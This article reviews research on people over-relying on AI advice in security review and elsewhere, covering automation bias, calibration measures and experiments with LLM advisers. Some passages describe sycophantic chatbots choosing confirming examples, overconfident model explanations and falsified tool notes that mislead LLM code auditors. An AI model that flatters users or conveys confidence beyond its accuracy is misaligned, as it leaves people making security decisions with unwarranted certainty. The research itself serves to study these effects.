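# Over-reliance on AI advice in security review and risk assessment

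## What over-reliance on AI security advice is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on AI security advice means following an AI system's answers about danger more than is justified by their accuracy, the stakes and the effort of checking them. Most of these answers now come from large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and answer in text. People use them for four kinds of decision. In code review for vulnerabilities, a developer pastes in a login function and asks whether an attacker could get past it. In triage, an analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates alerts, asks whether a 3 a.m. login from abroad is an intrusion or an employee on holiday. In risk rating, a manager asks how serious it would be to leave an old file server unpatched for another month. The fourth kind arises with AI agents,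 which take actions, such as running commands, as well as giving answers. When an agent tries to delete a folder, for example, a programmer has to answer a permission prompt, a request that a person approve one action before the agent carries it out.

The opposite failure, under-reliance or algorithm aversion, is rejecting AI advice that it would have been better to follow. It can do just as much harm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct identification from the ship's combat system.

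### Who makes the decision

Organisations divide security decisions between AI and people in three ways. The AI may only advise, as when a developer reads a model's assessment and then decides whether to ship the code. The AI may decide subject to a person's approval, as when an assistant marks an alert as harmless and an analyst confirms the closure. The AI may also decide alone, allowing or blocking an agent's command without human review.

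Researchers can measure different things in each case. A person who receives advice usually has their own opinion, which a researcher can record. A person who approves an AI's requests may not have formed one, and approving many similar requests reduces their attention (approval fatigue). When the AI decides alone, the reliance lies in the earlier choice to delegate rather than in deferring case by case, and the relevant measure is the AI's own error rates. Most research covers the advisory arrangement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that all the prevailing definitions of appropriate reliance assume a person makes the final decision.

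### Automation bias in aviation and medicine

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied people who worked with automated cockpit aids. They used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. This bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a developer merges a flawed function because the scanner reported nothing. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an analyst locks out an innocent employee because the assistant reported a hijacked account.

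*Automation*, Skitka's late-1990s report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows both kinds of error. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, tracking a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

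Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. In a follow-up experiment, neither a second crew member nor an instruction to verify every directive made a measurable difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change errors of omission.

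*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) linked this work to the study of complacency, in which people pay less attention to an automated task when other tasks compete for it. The paper reported that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

In medicine, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed the evidence in 2012 and found that wrong advice from clinical software led to errors of commission. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures do not measure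 how the same readers would have done without advice.

### The measures

The basic measure is the follow rate, the share of cases in which a person adopts the AI's answer. An overall follow rate is not very informative, because people should adopt the AI's answer when it is right. Researchers need to calculate the share of right answers that people adopt and, separately, the share of wrong answers that they adopt.

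Kahn and colleagues' experiment shows how easy it is to mix up the denominators. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 young members of the public to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered advice and a chance to change the answer. Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials and cadets in 3.9%, but these totals include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the paper's statistical model gives rates of 18.2% and 8.3%.

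A further trap is agreement. If an analyst already thinks an alert is harmless and the AI agrees, the outcome cannot reveal whether the analyst relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore restricts the count to disagreements, which leaves four outcomes for a yes-or-no question:

| Person's own answer | AI's answer | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
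| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups in their study rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The number of trials they count matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% probably includes many trials in which people already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

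To fill in the table, a researcher has to collect the person's own answer before showing the AI's, as 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed do. Researchers using the older method compare only the AI's answer and the final one, so they count a person as over-reliant even if that person would have made the same mistake alone. But asking people to answer first is also known to reduce over-reliance, so experiments that do this may understate over-reliance at work, where the AI's answer often comes first.

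Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated analyst or AI calls alerts harmless with 90% confidence, about nine in ten of them are harmless. The miss rate is the share of dangerous items that a reviewer lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags or blocks. A reviewer who passes 5 of 20 vulnerable functions and flags 18 of 180 sound ones has a miss rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

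Questionnaires about trust cannot replace any of these measures. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define over-reliance as a behavior, such as a programmer accepting LLM-written code that contains a security hole. People's trust in an aid may not match how they use it. Skitka's students, for example, underrated the aid but still followed it when it was wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also warn that the standard measures fit conversations with an LLM badly. A code review may identify three real flaws, report a fourth that doesn't exist and miss a fifth, and a developer who fixes two of the three real flaws has neither followed the advice nor rejected it.

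### A worked example

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 security assessments and gets 95% of them right. If people follow 80% of its 50 wrong answers, 40 errors pass. If a better model gets 99% right and people still follow 80% of its 10 wrong answers, only 8 errors pass. The harm falls by four fifths even though deference, the tendency to go along with the AI, hasn't changed.

The follow rate might be higher with the better model. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a more capable system's errors are harder to detect because its output is more convincing. But even if people followed every wrong answer from the better model, 10 errors would pass, compared with 40 before.

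Following a wrong answer is not irrational either, since nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and always works. Someone who checks everything the first model says will find one error in every 20 checks, or every 5 hours. With the second model, it is one in every 100 checks, or every 25 hours. Five hours is well spent finding a flaw that exposes a customer database, but it is a long time to spend finding a misjudged warning about an internal test page. People over-rely on a model when they skip checks that would have been worth making, and accepting one wrong answer does not show that they did.

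The right answers belong in the sum as well. Say the question is always yes or no, and people override 4% of the AI's right answers:

| Per 1,000 assessments | AI 95% right | AI 99% right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed | 40 | 8 |
| Right answers overridden | 38 | 40 |
| Errors by person and AI together | 78 | 48 |
| Errors if people accepted every answer | 50 | 10 |

Whether 78 errors is a good result depends on how many these people would make without the AI. The AI helped them if they would have made 100 errors alone, but hurt them if they would have made 30, even though the follow rates are the same. A study therefore has to compare people's performance with their own unaided performance or at least, as Skitka did, with that of similar people who have no aid.

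The people in the first column made more errors by accepting wrong advice (40) than by rejecting right advice (38), which by the usual definition suggests over-reliance. But they would have made only 50 errors if they had accepted all the advice, fewer than they actually made, which suggests under-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same contradiction in published experiments.

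Guo and colleagues' way out is to separate how much people defer from how well they choose when to. They define the reliance level as a conditional probability:

reliance level = Pr(final decision = AI's answer, given that the AI's answer ≠ the person's own)

They then work out the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and weighs it perfectly. A person above that level over-relies, and a person below it under-relies. Let R be the ideal decision-maker's expected score, Rm the best score anyone could reach at the person's actual reliance level, and B the score the person actually gets. The scale, Δ, is the gap between R and the better of the human alone and the AI alone. The loss then splits in two:

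- reliance loss = (R − Rm) / Δ, the cost of deferring too much or too little
- discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / Δ, the cost of deferring in the wrong cases

Because both are in units of payoff, a mistake that reduces the payoff only slightly counts for little. In the example, people overrode 48 answers, only 10 of which were wrong. If all 48 had been wrong, 2 errors would have remained instead of 78. No real reviewer has the information to choose that well, but telling these people to trust the AI less would not address most of their problem, which is choosing which answers to override.

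### Why security is a hard case

Accuracy is a poor guide when dangerous items are rare. If 10 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks, an assistant that calls every alert harmless is 99.9% accurate but has a miss rate of 100%. An assistant with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5% is far more useful. It flags 9 of the attacks along with about 500 harmless events, so fewer than 2 in 100 of its flags are real, and only one of its roughly 9,500 "harmless" verdicts is wrong. An analyst who works with it for a month will learn, correctly, that most of its flags are false alarms and that its reassurances are almost never wrong. Both lessons make the analyst more likely to miss an attack. The 1,000-assessment example also doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so its 40 passed errors could all be false alarms or could include every dangerous item.

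Experience does not correct this, because feedback comes late or never. A developer who ships a vulnerable function does not find out until someone exploits it, and perhaps not even then, since a careful intruder may leave no sign. People therefore cannot learn the AI's miss rate by working with it. To measure it, an organisation has to plant known flaws among the real items or have someone recheck a sample of the items it has already passed.

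The arithmetic above treats errors as random, but an attacker who discovers one kind of malicious code that the AI calls safe can send that kind every time. A 1% error rate on a test set is therefore a poor guide to how often the AI will be wrong about an attacker's code. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested LLMs in the role of users who rely on a tool's advice. The models audited C and C++ functions with notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. False assurances that a missing safety check was present cut the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often. Liu and Gao point out that an attacker would choose to claim that the code is safe.

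## Why AI answers raise confidence even when they are wrong

When a developer asks an LLM whether a login function is safe, the reply comes within seconds, in complete sentences and with reasons. A wrong reply looks much like a right one. The usual account of how such a reply turns into confidence has four steps, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others:

1. A fluent, complete answer arrives, even if the model has little basis for it.
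2. The reader takes the answer's form as a sign of its quality. Experiments have confirmed this for length and for phrases such as "I am sure". The effect of fluency itself is an inference.
3. The reader's threshold for "I know enough" drops. Experiments show that people who can get an AI answer almost stop saying "I don't know", but a lower threshold is only one possible reason.
4. The reader stops checking. This is mostly an inference, because the main experiments did not record whether people checked anything.

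*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), which summarises other research, links instant, fluent answers to less checking. A sense of difficulty normally prompts people to check, and these answers remove it.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

An LLM writes by giving each possible next piece of text a probability, so researchers can measure how much probability it gives each answer. On a multiple-choice question, it might give option C 46%. The user sees only a paragraph explaining why the answer is C, and may then be 95% sure that C is correct.

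*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference with 301 adults. Each person saw a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions.

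The calibration gap compares how far the model's confidence and the reader's confidence each stray from the model's real accuracy. To calculate the error, the researchers sort the N confidence ratings into bins and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin Bₘ:

calibration error = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |confidence(Bₘ) − accuracy(Bₘ)|

If a reader gives each of 20 answers a 90% chance of being right and only 12 (60%) are right, the reader's confidence in that group is 30 points too high. The calibration gap is the reader's calibration error minus the model's.

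The discrimination gap is the model's score for telling right answers from wrong ones minus the reader's score. The score is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
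| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination: readers, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Readers given the default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at this.

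The calibration gap is probably smaller in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o got only 63% of its questions right, compared with 85% in the larger set they came from. That alone would make a reader who expected its usual accuracy look overconfident. But the hard questions don't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models' own probabilities separated the two much better on the same questions.

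### Length and wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed the explanations. Some were long, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others were short (24 to 34 words) or just stated the answer and how sure the model was (about 9 words). Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra words did not make the answers more accurate. The extra words also did not help readers spot errors. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements.

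Wording also had a strong effect on readers' trust, which was highest for "I am sure", lower for "I am somewhat sure" and lowest for "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore simulated wording that matched the model's own confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two agreed, such as those for "I am not sure" explanations of answers to which the model gave a low probability. Both gaps narrowed, as the "matched wording" rows show. The researchers chose the cut-offs for low, medium and high confidence that worked best on these same data, which makes the result look better than it otherwise would. But for GPT-3.5, readers still did better than with default explanations when the researchers averaged over all the cut-offs they tried.

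Matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%. Similarly, a developer who learns that a verdict is uncertain still needs a test, a tool or a colleague to find out whether the code is safe.

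These models date from 2022 to 2024 and are several generations old. Newer models make fewer errors, but these results don't show whether their explanations convey doubt any better. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more confident than the models are. First, developers train models on human ratings, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. Second, once a model has given an answer, it may go on to produce text that fits it. The experiment encouraged this by giving the model its answer and asking it to explain it.

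Explanations do not always raise confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, people who saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and people who saw no explanation. Average confidence in their decisions was almost the same across the three groups, between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale.

### Why people stop saying "I don't know"

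Someone who is unsure whether an alert is harmless can leave it open or pass it to a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to hold back like this. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. Some could get advice from an LLM called Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked questions that it nearly always got wrong, to rule out the possibility that people were sensibly following a reliable tool.

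In Study 1a people could query the model live, but about 10% of requests failed. The later studies used stored replies, three for each question. Studies 2 to 4 added a version in which people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 3 they saw a reminder of these payoffs at every question. In Study 4 the advice appeared automatically.

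| Study | People | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
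| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" responses in every experiment, including the one in which nobody asked for the advice. It also lowered the number of correct answers, so some people missed questions they would otherwise have got right.

Only Study 2 measured confidence. With no money at stake, people without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average, close to the 28% of questions they got right. People with AI rated theirs at 75.9 and got 10% right. Part of the difference in confidence may arise because people without AI declined more questions and presumably gave those low ratings. But even if they had rated every declined question at zero, their confidence in their other answers would have averaged only about 36.

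With money at stake, people with AI did slightly better, asking for advice less often (4.93 times out of six in Study 2, down from 5.44) and getting more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money at stake would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments supported this prediction. AI reduced "I don't know" answers by about as much with money at stake as without.

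Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if a participant had a better than even chance of being right, so both groups in Study 2 answered too often. The averages imply a loss of about 7 cents over six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it.

The advice was almost always wrong. One of the 18 stored replies gives the turtle's colour as green, which the researchers' answer key accepts, and another, describing a white football kit with blue trim, comes close to an accepted answer. Someone who copied every reply would have scored about 6%, or 11% if the researchers accepted the football kit answer. People with AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%, so most of them were probably copying most of the time.

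Marcoccia and colleagues think that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough. They acknowledge that people may instead trust the AI, or that having an answer to hand may make it feel easier to commit to one. Their experiments cannot separate these explanations. Giving another group the same wrong answers from a person, or as single words without the fluent sentence around them, would have helped. Marcoccia and colleagues note that Shaw and Nave also found lower accuracy and higher confidence in 2026 among people who consulted an AI that made errors.

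### When the AI agrees with a guess

An AI can also make people overconfident without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot picks examples that fit what the user already believes.

Suppose a user has seen some initial evidence d₀ and gives each possible explanation h a probability p(h | d₀). The user tells the chatbot their current guess, h\*. The chatbot replies with an example, d₁, of the kind one would expect if h\* were true. The user takes it for independent evidence and updates. Averaged over the possible guesses and examples, the result is:

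E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

On average, users end the conversation with the same beliefs they started with, no closer to the truth. But each user sees a series of examples that fit their own guess and grows more certain of it. This happens even to perfectly rational users if they do not know how the chatbot chooses its examples.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with GPT-5.1. People saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had three rounds to work out the rule behind them, which was that all the numbers must be even. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might then see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. Only 5.9% of people who used the chatbot with its default behaviour found the rule, compared with 29.5% of people who saw even numbers chosen without regard to their guess. The default chatbot also raised confidence about as much as one explicitly instructed to be sycophantic.

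Security analysts may become more confident without good reason when they include their own theory in a question to an AI. An analyst who writes "this login is probably the employee on holiday" may get back three true details that fit a holiday. If those details fit a stolen password equally well, they don't help the analyst tell which explanation is right, but the analyst may still feel surer.

### Judging one's own work after using AI

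People also have to judge how well they have done with the AI's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, had 246 people use GPT-4o on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They solved 13.0 on average but thought they had solved 16.5. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* presents this as an effect of AI, but the second experiment, which included a group without AI, does not support that reading:

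| | With AI (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers, out of 100 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Confidence in wrong answers, out of 100 | 82.6 | 73.0 |

Both groups overestimated their scores by about four problems, even though the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate estimates. They were about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with discrimination scores of 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without. AI users made fewer errors, but they were more confident in the errors they did make.

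In both experiments, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests that self-assessment may be hard because people normally judge their ability partly by the quality of what they produce, and a novice with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* is less favourable to AI than the second experiment. It found that confidence matched accuracy most closely among people who made diagnostic decisions without help.

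The evidence on whether people checked the AI's answers is indirect. Aalto University reports that most people in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments rarely prompted the AI more than once per question. In the first experiment, however, people sent 11,944 prompts for 4,920 questions, an average of 2.4 per question, so at least some must have sent follow-up prompts.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan events such as a camping trip. They gave a randomly chosen half advice from GPT-4, after secretly removing three important steps for each event. People with the advice covered 55.5% of the points in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for people without it. But they included only 17.9% of the removed steps, while people without advice included 24.7%. The advice also raised people's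 confidence in the AI. Average confidence in their own planning did not differ between the groups, although Colombatto and colleagues see signs in a more detailed analysis that the advice raised it.

The result for the removed steps matches what happened with the students in Skitka's study, who did better overall with an aid but missed more of the events it failed to flag.

### How far the findings apply to security

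Security work differs from film trivia in that a developer can check a function by reading it or attacking it with hostile input, whereas few people can work out the colour of a turtle in a film by thinking harder. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the subject should make no difference, because the effect depends on having a fluent answer available, but they tested only films. Weak discrimination also appears with academic questions, trivia and logic problems, so it is probably not limited to one subject. None of these experiments tested security professionals on their own work, so they don't justify expecting "I don't know" answers to fall from 44% to 3% in a security operations centre. Studies in which developers judge the security of code they wrote with AI help are a closer test.

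The AI in the film experiments was also unusually bad. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered most of them correctly. All three failed only on the hardest question, about a vehicle in an Italian comedy. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually right.

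They also argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. This claim is too strong, since participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would fail. If they believed from experience that an AI gets about three in four such questions right, a confidence of 75.9 was reasonable. The versions with money at stake give better evidence of over-reliance. The advice was the same, yet people asked for it less and got more answers right, so some of them must have had useful knowledge or doubts that participants in the other versions left unused. Those participants had little reason to make the effort, because they had no money at stake.

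Some features of AI answers, such as length, sure-sounding wording and agreement with the user's guess, raise confidence whether the answer is right or wrong. Confidence can still be related to correctness. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people were more confident in both the LLM's response and their own final answer when the LLM was right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a small difference in the same direction, about 5.8 compared with 5.7 out of seven.

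Confidence in a good tool can be justified without helping people find the tool's errors. Suppose an AI gets 95% of its security verdicts right and a developer is 95% confident in every one. The developer is perfectly calibrated but has a discrimination score of 0.5. If they have time to recheck 100 out of 1,000 verdicts, their confidence won't help them choose which ones, so they will find about 5 of the 50 errors. As models improve, people who trust every answer become better calibrated without getting any better at spotting errors.

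## How often people follow wrong AI advice

Published figures for how often people follow wrong AI advice range from about 8% to about 80%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers set up their experiments and which cases they count. The highest figures come from reasoning puzzles in which people could ask a chatbot for help, and the lowest from an aircraft-identification task in which people answered first and then received advice.

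### Reasoning puzzles with a rigged assistant

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Participants worked on seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind immediately and the right one takes a little thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

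Each puzzle came with a GPT-4o chat window that people could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

Study 1 took place in a laboratory with 359 people, of whom 238 could consult an AI assistant while solving puzzles and 121 could not. Those with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These two figures include the puzzles on which they did not consult it.

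The assistant also raised average confidence by 11.7 points, from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100. The assistant was wrong about half the time, so people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles. That was still about 5 points more than people without it, which justified some of their added confidence. But confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy, and it did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

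The 79.8% figure overstates the harm. Shaw and Nave did not record people's answers before they saw the advice, and many people reach the same wrong answer by themselves. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the whole drop came from puzzles on which people consulted the assistant, they lost about 27 right answers per 100 consultations. They adopted about 80 wrong answers per 100 consultations, so they would have got most of those puzzles wrong without the advice.

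Wrong advice cost 14.3 points of accuracy and right advice added 25.2. From these two numbers one can work out how accurate an assistant must be to help on balance:

break-even accuracy = loss from wrong advice / (loss from wrong advice + gain from right advice)

For Study 1 this gives 14.3 / 39.5, or about 36%, assuming people would consult and follow the assistant just as often if it were more or less accurate. Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that a good AI system helps people when it is right and does not harm them when it is wrong. This assistant did harm people when it was wrong, but such a system can still benefit people overall if its errors are rare enough.

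### Time limits, pay and feedback

In Studies 2 and 3, participants could use the assistant on every puzzle except one, which was placed at random and provided the unaided score. The follow rates below cover only puzzles on which people consulted the assistant, while the accuracy figures cover all puzzles. A dash means that Shaw and Nave report the accuracy figure only for subgroups.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Solved unaided | Solved, AI right | Solved, AI wrong |
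|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% | – | – |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% | – | – |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Study 2 gave about half of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit made people less accurate but did not make them consult the assistant or follow its wrong answers more often. Participants with the limit followed its right answers less often, perhaps partly because some ran out of time.

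People with a time limit seem to have gained more from right advice and lost less to wrong advice than people without one, because they would have solved fewer puzzles alone. Among people with 30 seconds, those who consulted the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, while those who consulted it once or never solved 34.0%. Without a limit, the corresponding figures were 80.0%, 20.4% and 51.5%. People chose how often to consult the assistant, so the groups may differ in other ways.

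In Study 3, about half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong rather than less trusting of all the assistant's advice.

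Wrong advice harmed the paid group at least as much as the group without pay or feedback. The paid group solved 64.2% of puzzles unaided and 45.5% when the assistant was wrong, a drop of 18.7 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for the other group. For people to do as well with the assistant as without it, the assistant would have to be right about 31% of the time for the unpaid group and 53% for the paid group. The unaided scores are imprecise because each person attempted only one puzzle without the assistant.

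The more accurate people are on their own, the more accurate an assistant has to be to help them. If an experienced developer correctly judges 90% of functions without help, right advice can raise that figure by at most 10 points. If wrong advice lowers it by 30 points, the AI has to be right more than 75% of the time to improve the developer's overall accuracy.

Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. Pay probably has some effect by itself, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that people with money at stake sought and followed AI advice less.

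It is hard to say whether participants in the first two experiments over-relied on the assistant, because they had no reason to expect a well-known chatbot to fail on half of the puzzles. The paid group in Study 3 is a clearer case. Copying every answer would have given them a score of about 50%, well below the 64.2% they managed alone, and the feedback gave them a chance to notice. They still followed most of the wrong advice, though they had only six puzzles to learn how unreliable the assistant was. Those who often consulted it got about 63% of puzzles right, compared with about 65% for those who rarely or never did.

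### "Cognitive surrender" and automation bias

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a specific task, such as doing a sum on a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave's concept of surrender is part of a larger theory that adds AI as a System 3 outside the brain. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection tool for people who use LLMs, adopts the distinction between surrender and offloading.

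Surrender and automation bias are more similar than Shaw and Nave suggest. They argue that automation bias refers to particular errors of omission and commission, whereas surrender is a broader disposition to depend on the AI. But Mosier and Skitka had already defined automation bias as a failure to look for and weigh evidence, and treated the errors as its results.

The new term, surrender, covers two things that error counts miss. The first is accepting the AI's answer without checking it when the answer happens to be right. A developer who accepts 19 correct verdicts without reading the code has made no mistake yet, but has no protection if the twentieth is wrong. The second is people's confidence in answers they did not work out themselves.

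Shaw and Nave classified responses by the final answer alone, without observing whether people scrutinized the AI's advice. For puzzles on which people had consulted the assistant and received a wrong answer, they counted giving the AI's answer as surrender (73.2% across the three experiments) and overriding it with the right answer as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people overrode the AI but were also wrong. This rule counts people as surrendering even if they thought hard before settling on the tempting wrong answer, and as offloading even if they ignored the AI and solved the puzzle without delegating anything.

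*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and distinguished between whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. Nearly all of the studies measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly. Two developers who accept the same wrong verdict count equally toward the follow rate, but they need different help if one never checked it and the other ran a test that missed the flaw. Shaw and Nave's results show that people often adopted wrong answers and that access to the assistant made them more confident. A plausible explanation is that people stopped thinking, but this still needs a direct test.

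Surrender can sometimes be reasonable. Shaw and Nave write that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw warns that people who find AI reliable for structured work such as coding may also trust it in areas where it is less accurate. For example, a developer who has seen an AI write working code might assume that it can also judge whether the code is secure. None of the three experiments tested whether trust spreads this way.

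### Who defers more

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's experiments. In Study 1, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of adopting a wrong answer once they had consulted the assistant. Trust also predicted following wrong advice in Study 2. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so people's experience with the assistant may also have affected how much they trusted AI.

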